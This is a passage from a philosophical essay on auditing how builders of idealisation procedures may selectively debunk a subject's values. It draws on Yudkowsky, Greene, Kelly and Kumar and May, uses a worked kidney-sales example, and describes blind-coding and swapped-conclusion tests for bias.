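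The philosopher Arthur Ripstein disagrees. In a passage that Sobel quotes, he claims that there are too many possible conditions for anyone to choose among them without considering the results. The dispute is still open, since Enoch has answered Sobel's reply. For an audit, each side seems to be right about different decisions. Sobel's reason works well for accuracy, order and vividness. It gives no guidance on whether Daniel should become more lenient, how to weigh Ruth's two convictions or when to stop, and Ripstein's claim is more plausible for those decisions. An auditor should examine them most closely, because a builder who justifies them by the result is relying on their own sense of what looks right.

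Sobel also doubts that philosophers choose full information to rig the answer, because it is so hard to know what a highly idealised person would want. This is a fair defence of someone who only proposes a definition, but not of a builder who runs a limited procedure on Ruth, reads the result and can then change the settings.

### Letting the subject decide

A defender of idealisation can reply that the subject's own wishes should settle these choices. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the machine checks whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before it works out what that volition favours. If Ruth says squeamishness should not influence her view of the law, a builder who discounts it is following her instructions. This answers part of the worry, because when Ruth makes a choice freely, the builder does not make it for her.

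Carlsmith objects that this gives wishes about procedure unjustified authority. Suppose Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and also wishes she did not. Most procedures would remove the cruel desire and keep the wish to be rid of it. But both are desires, and one being about the other does not explain why it should take priority. He allows that there may be a case for giving consistency special status, but he does not make it.

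The same problem arises with Ruth. Under the defender's reply, her remark about squeamishness can delete her recoil from kidney sales, but her recoil can never overturn the remark. In ordinary reflection, either can correct the other. If Ruth learned that her rule would move her from 3 to 8, she might decide the rule was too sweeping.

The builder also influences Ruth's answer by choosing the question. Ruth will probably say no if asked whether squeamishness should decide the law. She may also say no if asked whether the law should ignore convictions that people find hard to put into words. These two answers support opposite treatments of the same feeling. An auditor should therefore get the exact question and Ruth's reply. The auditor should also check that the builder showed Ruth how her rule would affect her other values and asked whether she still wanted it.

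### A decision log

The builder should record each decision when they make it, along with the option taken, the options rejected, the reason, the date and whether anyone on the team had seen any results, including pilot runs and early drafts. Someone who disagrees with the builder about kidney sales should help list the rejected options, because a team may not notice alternatives that none of its members would choose.

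To test a builder's reasons, Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to those al-Qaeda programmers, and then follows it himself. A builder who favours kidney sales can similarly ask whether they would accept the same reason from a team that opposed such sales.

The last column matters because small choices multiply. Eight decisions with two options each allow 2⁸ = 256 procedures. A builder who ran them all and kept the result they liked best would have used 8 bits of influence on Yudkowsky's measure of gerrymandering, compared with the 1.6 bits he would allow. Looking at a result is sometimes acceptable. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, a veto that adds at most 1 bit.

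A builder who placed Ruth at 8 might submit the following log:

| Decision | Option taken | Options rejected | Reason | Date | Results seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Ruth alone | Ruth and her family | The clinic asked about Ruth | 2 March | No |
| Starting values | All her views on kidney sales | Only her own interests | The question is how she would vote | 2 March | No |
| Information | Published studies; films of patients and sellers, in random order | Estimates of thirty-year outcomes | The team cannot check the estimates | 4 March | No |
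| Arguments | Three from each side, chosen by that side | The team's own selection | Each side knows its best case | 4 March | No |
| Traits | No change beyond knowledge | More calm; more kindness | Ruth asked for neither | 5 March | No |
| Conflicts | The stronger conviction wins | Weighted average | A compromise would satisfy neither conviction | 19 March | Yes, two pilot runs |
| Stopping point | One month | One year | Longer forecasts are less reliable | 5 March | No |
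| Wording | A number, with any conditions she attaches | A number alone | The conditions affect what the number means | 5 March | No |

The auditor would start with the entry for 19 March. Its late date does not prove bias, since a pilot run can expose a real fault in a rule, but the auditor can ask the builder to repeat the work with the rejected option. With the weights given earlier, a weighted average puts Ruth at 5.6, so this one decision accounts for 2.4 of the 5 points by which the builder revised Ruth's view. If the builder then changes the rule, the builder should record the change in a new row and keep the old entry. An early date does not clear the other seven decisions, because the auditor can't tell from the log whether a builder guessed the effect of a choice before any results came in.

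## How disfavoured values come to be explained away

A builder can easily guess the effect of choosing which motives the procedure treats as discreditable. The procedure will discount the values that rest on those motives, and the builder usually knows beforehand which values those are. Discounting a value because of what caused the person to hold it is called *debunking*. The first of Ruth's teams debunked her recoil from kidney sales by attributing it to squeamishness, while the second team did not discount it.

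Debunking looks most reasonable in Yudkowsky's case of Fred, whose decision to kill Steve disappears once the procedure reduces the hatred behind it. Suppose Fred instead decides to hide his sister from the police. He says he is doing it because she is harmless, but his real reason is that he loves her, and he has never considered whether she is harmless. A procedure that reduced his love would remove this decision too, and Fred, loving her less, might be horrified at what he had planned. The method is the same in both cases, and it gives the builder no rule for reducing hatred but not love.

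Yudkowsky imagines someone who biases the process towards positive emotions by extrapolating people's compassion and leaving out their hatred. The decision that compassion is positive came from a human mind, so he wants the procedure to extrapolate people's own judgements about their emotions, so that the programmers do not have to guess which emotions are good.

The best reason for reducing Fred's hatred seems to be that Fred himself disowns it. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and Yudkowsky supposes that this wish would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred learned that no such beings exist. Fred has no comparable wish to stop loving his sister.

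A builder can easily take this permission too far. Fred disowns hatred as a reason for killing, but this does not entitle a builder to discount his wish to see Steve in court. The permission also depends on the subject. If Fred's neighbour thinks it is a virtue to hate cruel people, a builder who reduces the neighbour's hatred is acting on the builder's own morality. Yudkowsky accepts that many people might be like the neighbour. He considers the possibility that only 20% of humanity cares about being nice, and still thinks it dangerous to adjust the starting design to rule out the consequences. Carlsmith's question about Harriet applies even to Fred: why should a wish about a desire take priority over the desire?

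### The form of a debunking argument

A debunking argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Factor F causes the subject to hold value V.
2. F has no bearing on whether V is sound.
3. So the procedure should discount V.

The first premise is a factual claim that a psychologist could test, while the second is a moral judgement. Kumar and May (2019) point out in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* that experiments alone cannot justify the moral judgement. For example, researchers might discover that racial bias makes people judge African American defendants more harshly. This discovery discredits those judgements only if race itself has no bearing on how blameworthy someone is. Hardly anyone would dispute that moral premise, so the argument is strong.

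Without the second premise, the first gives no reason to discount a value, because every value has a cause. Yudkowsky says of morality in general that there is a physical explanation for anyone's statement that something matters, and that the explanation does not make it matter less. Suppose Ruth recoils from kidney sales because the thought of surgery turns her stomach, and pities people on the waiting list because her father spent four years on dialysis. A builder who remarks that she only feels the pity because of her father has not yet given a reason to discount it, since living with a sick father may have taught her what illness is like rather than distorted her view of it.

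The builder's own values can therefore influence the second premise, so two builders who agree on what caused each value can still discount different ones. A builder who favours kidney sales may find it obvious that queasiness is irrelevant and that a patient's daughter knows something important. A builder who opposes them may find it obvious that Ruth overlooks the sellers because of one patient, and that people can recoil from a wrong before they can explain it.

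According to Kumar and May, a debunking argument succeeds only if its moral premise is more plausible than the belief it attacks. If Ruth is more confident that kidney sales are wrong than that queasiness is irrelevant, the argument gives her little reason to change her mind. An idealisation should compare Ruth's confidence in the two claims, so the builder needs to ask her about both.

Debunking a belief, in Kumar and May's sense, shows that the person's reasons for it are bad. This is less than builders may assume, because the belief could still be true, and the proper response is to withhold judgement. If the recoil were Ruth's only ground for opposing sales, debunking it would leave her without a supported position, but it would not move her to 8. The first team would need some other value of hers to justify that move. Kumar and May allow that when two of a person's beliefs conflict,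 discrediting one lends support to the other, so Ruth's belief that adults may decide what happens to their bodies could properly gain weight. An auditor should check that the interview record contains that belief.

### The intuitions that Greene and Singer spare

The main philosophical dispute over selective debunking concerns two kinds of moral theory. *Consequentialists* judge acts by their results. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, aim for the greatest total well-being. *Deontologists* hold that some acts, such as breaking a promise, can be wrong even when they have better results. The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer both favour consequentialism and argue that the origins of deontological intuitions discredit them.

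Greene compares two dilemmas. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people consider this acceptable. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people think that would be wrong. Greene's research suggests that the reaction to Footbridge comes from a fast, automatic system that relies heavily on emotion and evolved when our ancestors lived in small groups. He argues that we should not expect it to be reliable about unfamiliar modern problems, and that deontologists invent sophisticated reasons for conclusions they have already reached by intuition. He considers utilitarianism the most plausible theory left once these intuitions are set aside.

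Singer also has to explain why consequentialist intuitions survive the argument. He calls them rational intuitions. Natural selection would not favour people who cared as much about a stranger's happiness as about their own child's, so he concludes that the belief in equal consideration comes from reason. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer extended this defence in 2012, arguing that evolution easily explains egoism, and so discredits it, but does not explain universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good matters equally.

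The philosopher Tamler Sommers had already attacked Singer's version in a 2009 blog post. He pointed out that most people do not have the intuition that everyone's happiness counts equally, since they think it permissible or even obligatory to favour their own children. They do have a general wish that people not suffer, but that wish probably comes from evolved empathy. If an evolutionary origin discredits favouring one's children, it should discredit this wish too. A reader replied that Singer reaches equal treatment by reasoning, so it need not be intuitive. Sommers answered that calling an intuition rational does not show that it came from reason.

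The same difficulty affects universal benevolence. The principle gives no practical guidance until someone says what is good or bad for people. If part of the answer is that suffering is bad, natural selection is an obvious explanation of why we believe that.

Greene's different defence uses the example of Alice, who is attracted only to men over 6 foot 4 but does not know this. After each date, she explains her verdict by the man's wit or charm. Greene thinks deontologists rationalise in the same way. Sommers replies that the truth about Alice does not debunk her taste in men. She still likes tall men and now knows why. Similarly, people who think it is permissible to favour their own children can keep that view and stop claiming that they reached it by reasoning.

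Another reader objected that attraction needs no justification, whereas a moral view may. Sommers granted the point but said it would not help Greene separate the two groups of intuitions, because the wish to prevent suffering would need justification too.

The philosopher Guy Kahane, whom Kumar and May quote, argues more generally that evolutionary debunking cannot have "a legitimate piecemeal use in normative debate" because, if it works at all, it overturns our values on a huge scale. Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the brain research contributes little to Greene's case, which depends on the judgement that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills with their own hands. People can accept or reject that judgement without brain scans.

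Kumar and May agree with Greene that bodily force by itself seems morally irrelevant. But Greene's own findings indicate that force makes a substantial difference only when the harm is also active and intended. This combination is much less obviously irrelevant, and the law on battery treats it as important. The more accurate account of the cause therefore makes the moral premise harder to defend.

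These objections show that an evolutionary origin cannot by itself separate the intuitions Greene and Singer reject from those they keep. Likewise, a builder who discounts Ruth's recoil because it evolved but keeps her pity needs a further reason for treating the two differently, and an auditor should ask for it. The objections do not show that consequentialism is false, or that Greene and Singer chose their argument because of its conclusion.

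### The case against disgust

A builder could avoid some of these problems by giving a specific account of how one emotion goes wrong. Kelly does this for disgust in *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*. He argues that disgust combines two mechanisms, one that evolved to protect the gut from poison and another to protect the body from infection. Both produce many false alarms, because missing a real danger is worse than avoiding something harmless. Disgust later evolved to support social norms and group boundaries as well, but it kept its old properties. A fear of contamination helps people avoid disease, but it also makes them worry irrationally about moral taint. Disgust also varies between cultures and can make it easier to dehumanise people.

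Kelly concludes that disgust never justifies a moral judgement. A judgement made in disgust may still be correct, but only other reasons can support it. He does not say that every evolved mechanism is suspect, so his argument does not immediately extend to Ruth's pity. His argument gives her first team a better defence than the word "squeamishness" does.

Kelly admits, however, that he has no general test for when a mechanism is "problematic", and he expects that people will have to decide case by case. In one of his examples, from physics, untrained people expect an object dropped from an aeroplane to land directly below the point of release, and bombardiers have to learn to ignore this intuition. Anyone can confirm that mistake by seeing where the object lands, but nobody can observe whether Ruth's recoil is mistaken in a similar way. Judging case by case also lets a builder investigate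 the causes of values the builder rejects (*uncongenial* values) without ever investigating the causes of values the builder accepts (*congenial* values).

Someone disgusted by kidney sales might reply that their disgust is well tuned and responds only to real wrongs. Kelly answers that people on one side of a dispute cannot use their own reactions to show that those reactions are well tuned, because that assumes what they need to prove. The same rule applies to a builder who feels no disgust at kidney sales and treats this as evidence that Ruth is oversensitive.

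### Why sweeping debunking fails

Kelly describes his argument as selective, but Kumar and May count it as sweeping because it covers every moral belief based on disgust. They argue that sweeping debunkers face a dilemma. To discredit a large group of beliefs, a debunker must show that some process is the main basis for all of them and that the process is defective. Evidence for one of these claims usually weakens the case for the other.

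*Incidental* disgust, such as disgust at a bad smell in the room, is plainly irrelevant to the act a person is judging, but it also has little effect on the judgment. Kumar and May illustrate the typical size of the effect with a 100-point scale of wrongness, on which ordinary participants might give an act 5 and disgusted participants 15. Neither group thinks the act is seriously wrong. A meta-analysis found a small average effect, which was no longer significant after correcting for overestimates in the published studies. Changes in the wording or order of questions are just as irrelevant, but about 80% of people's intuitions stayed the same even in studies where such changes had some effect.

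Disgust at the act itself may have far more influence, but it is also harder to dismiss, because experience can adjust what disgusts people and the feeling may carry relevant information. Ruth may be recoiling at the thought of poor people undergoing surgery to benefit richer ones.

Evolution raises the opposite problem. It has clearly influenced moral beliefs, but Kumar and May doubt that it leads people away from the truth, since it favoured concern for fairness, reciprocity and the suffering of others. They compare evolution to a parent who punishes a child whenever she makes the parent angry. The child still learns something about right and wrong if lying and stealing are what anger the parent, even though the parent's anger may seem to have nothing to do with morality. A critic could object that this argument assumes what morality requires. Kumar and May reply that debunkers must also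 assume something about morality to claim that evolution leads people away from moral truth.

An auditor can use numbers to explain the dilemma to Ruth's first team. The difference between 5 and 15 on the 100-point scale corresponds to 1 point on Ruth's scale. If the team attributes its whole 5-point revision to disgust, it is claiming an effect five times that size. This is possible, because the trade itself disgusts Ruth. But the team then needs evidence that disgust is the main basis for her view, and a separate argument that this kind of disgust gives her no relevant information.

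### Narrow debunking by consistency

Kumar and May recommend that debunkers look at two similar cases that a person judges differently. If an irrelevant difference between the cases explains the different judgements, the person is not justified in holding both. Experiments suit this kind of argument because researchers can change one feature of a case and see whether people's answers change, whereas the complete cause of a moral belief is hard to find.

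Kumar and May's example is a study of parole decisions, in which judges granted parole to about 65% of applicants after a meal and to almost none just before one. Hunger has no bearing on who deserves parole, though Kumar and May caution that one study is not enough evidence for such an argument. The result is equally compatible with hungry judges being too harsh and with well-fed judges being too lenient, although popular accounts often infer the former. The argument establishes that the judges should treat similar applicants alike, but not how lenient they should be.

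This leaves a builder a lot of freedom. Suppose Ruth rates the sale of blood plasma at 8 and the sale of kidneys at 3, and only her queasiness about surgery explains the difference. A builder who favours kidney sales could raise their rating to 8, and one who opposes them could lower the plasma rating to 3. Both results are consistent, but they differ by 5 points on kidney sales. Kumar and May advise keeping the belief with more independent support. The builder should therefore ask Ruth how sure she is of each view, and why, before pointing out the conflict.

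Whether a difference seems relevant also depends on how it is described. Kumar and May note that a policy of favouring Black applicants seems to depend on skin colour, which sounds irrelevant, until someone describes the difference as a history of mistreatment. One builder might call a reaction queasiness about surgery, while another might call it concern about a permanent loss, since the body replaces plasma but not a kidney. An auditor should check which description Ruth herself accepts.

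### The regress challenge

Even narrow debunking relies on a moral judgement, and that judgement has a psychological cause of its own. In 2016 the philosopher Regina Rini argued that this leads to a regress. Yeo (2020), in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, examines the challenge using an experiment by Liao and colleagues. They asked people about a trolley dilemma called Loop, in which the side track holds one person and leads back to the five. People's verdicts depended on whether they saw Loop first or after another dilemma. Rini's challenge to anyone who uses this result to debunk the verdicts proceeds as follows:

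1. The debunker claims that a process whose verdicts change with the order of the questions does not track moral truth, unless people learned something relevant in between.
2. To support this claim, the debunker relies on other moral judgements, such as a refusal to accept that an act could be wrong when read about first and permissible when read about second.
3. If these judgements resemble the ones under attack, they may be unreliable too.
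4. Checking them requires further moral judgements, which also need checking, and so on.

Yeo replies that the second step is avoidable. People may understand from the concept of morality itself that the order of the questions is irrelevant, without generalising from particular verdicts. Rini had compared the debunker to someone testing whether a cat can recognise spiders, who apparently has to recognise spiders too. In Yeo's alternative test, one box contains a spider and another contains a ball of dust, and the tester doesn't know which is which. If the cat pounces at each box about half the time, the tester can conclude that it is bad at tracking spiders without having to identify one.

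The third step is also weaker than it looks. If the original verdicts are unreliable because they change with the order of the questions, the debunker needs to check the supporting judgements only for that fault. Wiegmann and colleagues found that verdicts about pushing a man off a bridge do not change with order, so a debunker could rely on those. Yeo argues that it would be unreasonable to demand proof that the supporting judgements have no faults.

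Yeo adds that even a genuine regress might only weaken the argument. Suppose the claim that order is irrelevant gains 0.1 in justification. This reduces the justification for the Loop verdicts by 0.1 × D, where D is the strength of the debunking argument. If the supporting judgements resemble those verdicts to degree S, they lose 0.1 × D × S. If they support the original claim with strength B, the claim loses 0.1 × D × S × B. Its net gain is:

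0.1 − (0.1 × D × S × B)

With D = 0.5, S = 0.7 and B = 1, the net gain is 0.065. Each strength lies between 0 and 1, and the gain disappears only if all three equal 1.

Yeo's reply works well for order effects, because people on both sides of almost any moral dispute would agree that order is irrelevant. It helps less with disgust. Yeo notes that one argument against disgust assumes that badness, unlike disgustingness, does not pass easily from one object to another, and a critic could challenge that assumption.

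Other debunking arguments concern errors of fact. Yeo's example is O'Neill's argument against sympathy. People attribute less pain to outsiders than to members of their own group, and some feel sympathy for robots, which feel no pain. A builder can use this kind of test without first settling a moral dispute, but it may discredit an emotion the builder would prefer to keep.

### When selectivity is legitimate

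Every value has a cause, so a builder who discounted all values with causes would have nothing left to idealise. The builder therefore has to choose which values to discount, and that choice depends on their *debunking standard*, the kind of cause they think discredits a value.

The builder should state this standard before learning which of the subject's values it will affect, and it should be precise enough for someone else to apply. "Discount disgust" is too vague, because someone applying it could not tell whether Ruth may keep her disgust at a surgeon who cheats a seller. A more precise version would be "discount any reaction that disappears when the subject reads the same facts without pictures of surgery". The standard can include exceptions. Kelly thinks disgust protects reasonably well against infection but is a poor moral guide, so a builder could let Ruth's disgust count when she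 judges whether a clinic is clean but not when she judges whether a trade is wrong.

The builder also needs a defence of the standard that does not depend on its results. Sensible answers about kidney sales, for example, are not enough to show that a standard is right. The builder may be able to show that the subject disowns the motive, as Fred does, or that the motive rests on a factual error. Otherwise, the builder can look for a principle that people on both sides of the issue accept. An unsupported claim that a feeling is primitive or irrational is not an independent defence.

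Finally, the discounted values must be the only ones that meet the standard. *Selective debunking* means debunking some values and sparing others, and it is biased when the spared values meet the same standard. Suppose that two of Ruth's reactions come from disgust at blood and needles. Her recoil from transplant surgery lowers her position by 5 points. Her horror of dialysis makes her want to shorten the waiting list, which raises her position by 3. Her position would be 5 without either reaction, so with both it is 5 − 5 + 3 = 3.

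| Reactions discounted | Ruth's position |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3 |
| Both | 5 |
| Only the recoil from surgery | 8 |
| Only the horror of dialysis | 0 |

A builder who applies the standard consistently, or does not apply it at all, can report only 3 or 5. To report 8 or 0, the builder has to discount one reaction and keep the other. A builder could do this without noticing, by asking what caused the recoil but not what caused the horror of dialysis. An auditor therefore has to investigate what caused the values the builder kept, as well as those the builder discounted, before measuring how evenly the builder applied the standard.

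## Checking whether debunking was applied evenly

To check for selective debunking, the auditor compares the values that meet the builder's standard for debunking with the values the builder struck out. The auditor takes that standard as given, whether or not arguments based on it are sound.

### The procedure

1. List every value the idealisation examined. Include the values the builder kept, and any in the interview record whose causes the builder never asked about.
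2. Sort the values into congenial and uncongenial, using a statement of the builder's views from before the work began.
3. Extract each debunking standard from the builder's stated reasons and rewrite it as a rule that someone else could apply. If the builder struck out a value without giving a reason, record that too.
4. Give the rule, and the evidence about each value's origin, to coders who know neither the builder's views nor which values the builder struck out. Working separately, they judge which values meet the standard.
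5. Compare how often the builder struck out values of each kind with how often values of each kind meet the standard.

A builder may apply one standard evenly and another unevenly, so the auditor should repeat the last two steps for each.

At the second step, the auditor should set aside values on which the builder has no view. Honeycutt and Jussim (2023), in *Political Bias in the Social Sciences*, give the reason in their criticism of a study by Reinero and colleagues, which tested whether left-leaning findings in psychology fail to replicate more often than right-leaning ones. Doctoral students and then online workers judged the political slant of the same 194 replication attempts, and neither set of judgements showed a difference. Using two separate groups of coders is worth copying. But Honeycutt and Jussim object that nobody had predicted political bias in studies without political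 content, so those studies were irrelevant, and the rest were too few to reveal a difference.

### A worked example

Suppose a builder who favours kidney sales has idealised the values of Ruth and several other people. The records contain 20 uncongenial values and 20 congenial ones (both numbers are invented). The builder used a single standard, which discounts reactions caused by disgust at blood and needles.

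| | Uncongenial | Congenial |
|---|---|---|
| Values examined | 20 | 20 |
| Values the builder struck out | 12 (60%) | 3 (15%) |
| Values that meet the standard, according to the coders | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) |

The builder struck out 60% of the uncongenial values and 15% of the congenial ones, a gap of 45 percentage points. This gap overstates the bias because a larger share of the uncongenial values met the standard. A builder who struck out exactly the values that met it would have removed 60% of the uncongenial values and 40% of the congenial ones, a gap of 20 points. The remaining 25 points come from uneven application.

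If the builder struck out only values that met the standard, those 25 points correspond to five congenial values that the builder kept but should have discounted. The auditor should check each value, because totals can match by accident. For example, the builder might have struck out eight uncongenial values that met the standard and four that didn't, while keeping four others that met it. The table would look the same, but the builder would have misjudged eight uncongenial values.

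The figure of 25 also assumes that applying a standard evenly means applying it every time. A more lenient builder might strike out only three-quarters of the values that meet it. Done evenly, that would also remove 15 values, 9 from one side and 6 from the other, for a gap of 15 points. Against that baseline, uneven application accounts for 30 points.

Chance is an unlikely explanation here. Twenty values met the standard, and the builder spared five, all of them congenial. A random choice of five from the 20 would give that result about once in 277 tries. A small audit is much less conclusive. If ten values met the standard, four of them congenial, and the builder spared two at random, both would be congenial 13% of the time.

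Careless coding can make a fair builder look biased. Suppose the coders misjudge one value in five at random. On average, they would report that 56% of the uncongenial values and 44% of the congenial ones meet the standard, which shrinks the expected gap from 20 points to 12. A fair builder's actual gap would still be 20 points, so the builder would seem to have 8 points of bias.

The auditor should therefore measure how well the coders agree rather than rely on their confidence. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked journal reviewers to rate the methodology of an invented psychology experiment. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce, the reviewers predicted agreement of 0.69, but their actual agreement was 0.03.

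### What blind coding cannot hide

The coders don't know the builder's views, but they may still recognise which side a value supports. Ruth's recoil from transplant surgery and her horror of dialysis could both be described as "she felt sick when she saw blood in a tube", which doesn't reveal the side. But if the description says she felt sick at the sight of a seller's scar, the coders can tell that the value counts against kidney sales. To test the masking, the auditor can ask the coders to guess whether each value counts for or against sales. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the masking has failed.

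Coders also have opinions about kidney sales. Choosing experts won't solve this, since Ditto and colleagues (2015) warn in *Political Bias is Tenacious* that knowledge, intelligence and a belief in one's own objectivity do not necessarily protect people from bias. The auditor can instead recruit coders from both sides of the debate and compare their judgements. If the two groups disagree mainly about values whose direction is obvious, the auditor should give less weight to the expected gap.

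A more serious problem is that the builder usually collected the evidence the coders rely on. Suppose 12 congenial values came from disgust, the same number as on the other side, but the builder asked too few questions about four of them for the coders to tell. The coders would find only eight. The builder's interviewing would then have produced the expected gap of 20 points, and all 45 points of the raw gap would come from bias. Before coding starts, someone other than the builder should ask the subjects the same questions about the causes of every value.

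### Swapping the conclusion

The auditor wouldn't need coders if two values had exactly the same origin. Real subjects rarely have such pairs of values, but an auditor can write them. In a *swapped-conclusion test*, the auditor randomly attaches the same evidence about a value's origin to either a congenial or an uncongenial value. One account might describe a man who, at fourteen, felt sick watching a film set on a hospital ward and has held his view ever since. In half the copies he thinks the law should forbid kidney sales, and in the rest he thinks it should allow them.

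Suppose the auditor gives the builder's team 20 accounts with uncongenial values and 20 with congenial ones, and the team strikes out 14 of the uncongenial values and 8 of the congenial ones. The gap is 70% − 40% = 30 points. It needs no correction for differences in origin, because random assignment makes the two groups' origins similar on average. With so few accounts, however, the standard error is about 15 points, so even a 30-point gap is only just distinguishable from chance.

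Abramowitz and colleagues (1975) used the same design to test peer reviewers. They sent psychologists a short report comparing the well-being of student political activists with that of other students. The report had two versions, identical except that the results and discussion swapped the two groups, so the activists were healthier in one and less healthy in the other. The reviewers thought they were helping to test a new evaluation form.

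According to *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (Duarte et al., 2015), the more liberal reviewers considered the report more publishable when it found the activists to be healthier, while the less liberal reviewers showed no such preference. This doesn't show that conservatives are fairer, because the experiment identified no conservative reviewers.

The bias appeared mainly in the reviewers' overall verdicts on publication. Abramowitz and colleagues found largely no effect on ratings of specific criteria of scientific quality, although Duarte and colleagues note that liberal reviewers also rated the statistical analysis as more adequate when they liked the result. An auditor might reasonably conclude that a builder should answer a narrow question about each value, such as whether the reaction fades when the subject reads the same facts without pictures, though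 narrow questions do not always help.

In Mahoney's experiment, reviewers rated the same methods differently depending on the result. He sent 75 reviewers for a behaviourist journal a manuscript describing an invented study, and received 67 reviews. The study tested whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them less interested in puzzles once the rewards stop. Behaviourists mostly denied that it does. For two of the groups of reviewers, Mahoney reversed the result by swapping two curves on a graph. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methodology 4.2 on average when the result suited behaviourism and 2.4 when it did not.

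The manuscript also contained an accidental error, an impossible division of eight children into threes. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who read a result that supported their views noticed it, compared with 10 of the 14 who read one that contradicted them. A builder who looks harder for disgust behind values they disagree with could likewise find it there more often, even if they apply the standard correctly to all the evidence they find. Mahoney inferred the reviewers' views from their connection with the journal, but an auditor can ask the builder about theirs directly.

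A more recent experiment included a useful control. Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud (2022), in *Ideological biases in research evaluations*, asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate invented research on relations between majority and minority groups. Finseraas explains in the slides *Ideologiske skjevheter i (trygde)forskningen* that the invented study was a randomised trial of meetings between ethnic Norwegians and newly arrived refugees. One version concluded that the meetings made participants more liberal in their attitudes, and the other concluded the opposite.

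The researchers judged the quality and relevance of the same design more favourably when they read the liberal conclusion. The conclusion made no difference when they evaluated an invented study of robots in elderly care. This control suggests that the researchers' politics caused the first result, rather than a general preference for interventions that work. An auditor of kidney-sales debunking could likewise include some accounts about an issue on which the builder has no opinion.

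Finseraas reports that only 17% of Norwegian social scientists disagreed with liberalising immigration policy, compared with 47% of the population. An average over such a group mostly reflects one side's reactions, so it is little guide to how the other side would behave. An auditor who wants to compare builders from both sides has to recruit enough of each.

Identical evidence can sometimes deserve different treatment. Duarte and colleagues describe an experiment by Ceci and colleagues in which 150 research review boards received proposals that differed only in whether they hypothesised discrimination against white men or against ethnic minorities. The boards approved the first kind less often. A board might defend this by saying the two studies carried different risks for their participants. Similarly, watching a father on dialysis for four years could teach someone a lot about patients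 but very little about sellers. The auditor should use only origins that bear equally on both values, and should agree with people from both sides on which ones do before showing the accounts to the builder.

Even a clear gap does not establish the builder's motive. People may doubt an unwelcome conclusion because they dislike it, or because they already had evidence against it. *Of preferences and priors* compared blinded and unblinded evaluations of politically relevant science in four studies with 4,010 participants in total, and it describes the role of motivated reasoning as contested. The distinction matters less for an audit of debunking, because a builder's confidence that kidney sales are harmless, even if it is well founded, is not evidence about what caused someone else to oppose them.

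### When the standard itself is slanted

A builder can pass every check so far by choosing a standard that only uncongenial values meet. Suppose the builder in the worked example drops the rule about blood and needles and instead discounts "disgust at putting a price on the body". The coders find that 12 of the 20 uncongenial values meet the new standard and none of the congenial ones do. The builder strikes out exactly those 12. The raw and expected gaps are now both 60 points, so the audit would detect no uneven application, although the builder treats the two sides less equally than before.

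In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) found a similar mistake in an earlier analysis of 71 research teams that had studied the effects of immigration. The earlier analysis held the teams' statistical choices constant and found no significant effect of the researchers' own views. But the teams' views affected their results largely through those choices, so holding the choices constant hid the effect. An auditor who subtracts whatever gap the standard produces can make the same mistake, and should report both the raw and corrected gaps.

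A standard can affect only one side of a debate without being biased. For example, a rule that discounts views based on a false death rate for kidney donors might affect only opponents of kidney sales, because only they believe that rate. The auditor has to ask whether the builder would have chosen the rule without knowing whom it would affect.

Greene's case against deontology shows how difficult this can be. As Kumar and May point out, Greene stipulates that his target is the intuitions that typically go with deontological theories, so the list contains only one camp's views from the start. But his standard discredits automatic reactions to unfamiliar problems, whichever camp they support. Kumar and May apply it case by case. They accept that it may count against some intuitions about property rights that hinder efforts to reduce wealth inequality, but not against intuitions about autonomy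 that condemn slavery. An auditor should also apply it to consequentialist intuitions about unfamiliar problems.

Fixing the standards before the interviews stops the builder from tailoring them to individual subjects, but anyone who follows the debate can predict that a rule against disgust will mostly affect opponents of kidney sales. Duarte and colleagues mention a "turnabout test" of whether people would accept an argument used against their own side. They complain that social scientists accept self-selection as the reason for the shortage of conservatives in their field, but reject it when other institutions use it to explain a shortage of women. Before fixing a standard, a builder should name some values they like that the standard could remove, and say whether they would accept losing them.

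The builder can also let opponents nominate some of the standards. Someone who opposes kidney sales might propose discounting any view that the subject would drop if no relative needed a transplant. Suppose this rule removes one uncongenial value and nine congenial ones, all of which the builder's rule had left in place. Together the two standards remove 13 uncongenial values and 9 congenial ones, and the expected gap falls from 60 points to 20. The auditor should not insist on a gap of zero, since one side's values may really have worse origins.

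Opponents can slant a standard as easily as the builder can. To guard against this, the auditor can mix the nominated standards with several that nobody nominated, remove any mention of kidney sales, and ask people from both camps how strongly each kind of cause discredits a value. If both camps rate a standard as weak, whoever nominated it should give a reason that does not depend on which values it removes. If the camps still disagree about a standard, the builder can run the idealisation with and without it and report both results.

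## Comparing subjects the builder agrees with and subjects the builder rejects

A builder who discounts values evenly can still favour one side, for instance by questioning opponents harder or ending an interview at a convenient moment. A symmetry check can reveal this because it covers the whole idealisation.

### Setting up the comparison

Before meeting any subject, the builder writes down for the auditor their own position on Ruth's original scale from 0 to 10 (say, 8) and where a well-informed person would probably end up. In a team, each member does this separately, because the position of the person who writes the interview questions may matter more than the team's average.

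Someone other than the builder then recruits subjects from both sides and pairs those who are equally far from the midpoint, such as Ruth at 3 and Daniel at 7. The two may still differ in ways that affect how far an unbiased procedure would move them.

People usually change weak convictions more easily than strong ones. If Daniel has supported sales for twenty years and Ruth formed her view last week, Ruth will probably move further, whoever the builder is. The auditor can ask both how sure they are, how long they have held their view and whether it would affect their vote.

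The auditor also needs to test what each subject knows and note the direction of their errors. Ruth and Daniel might each get 6 out of 10 on a quiz. But if all four of Ruth's errors make sales look more dangerous than they are, while Daniel's go in both directions, correcting the errors will change Ruth's view more than Daniel's.

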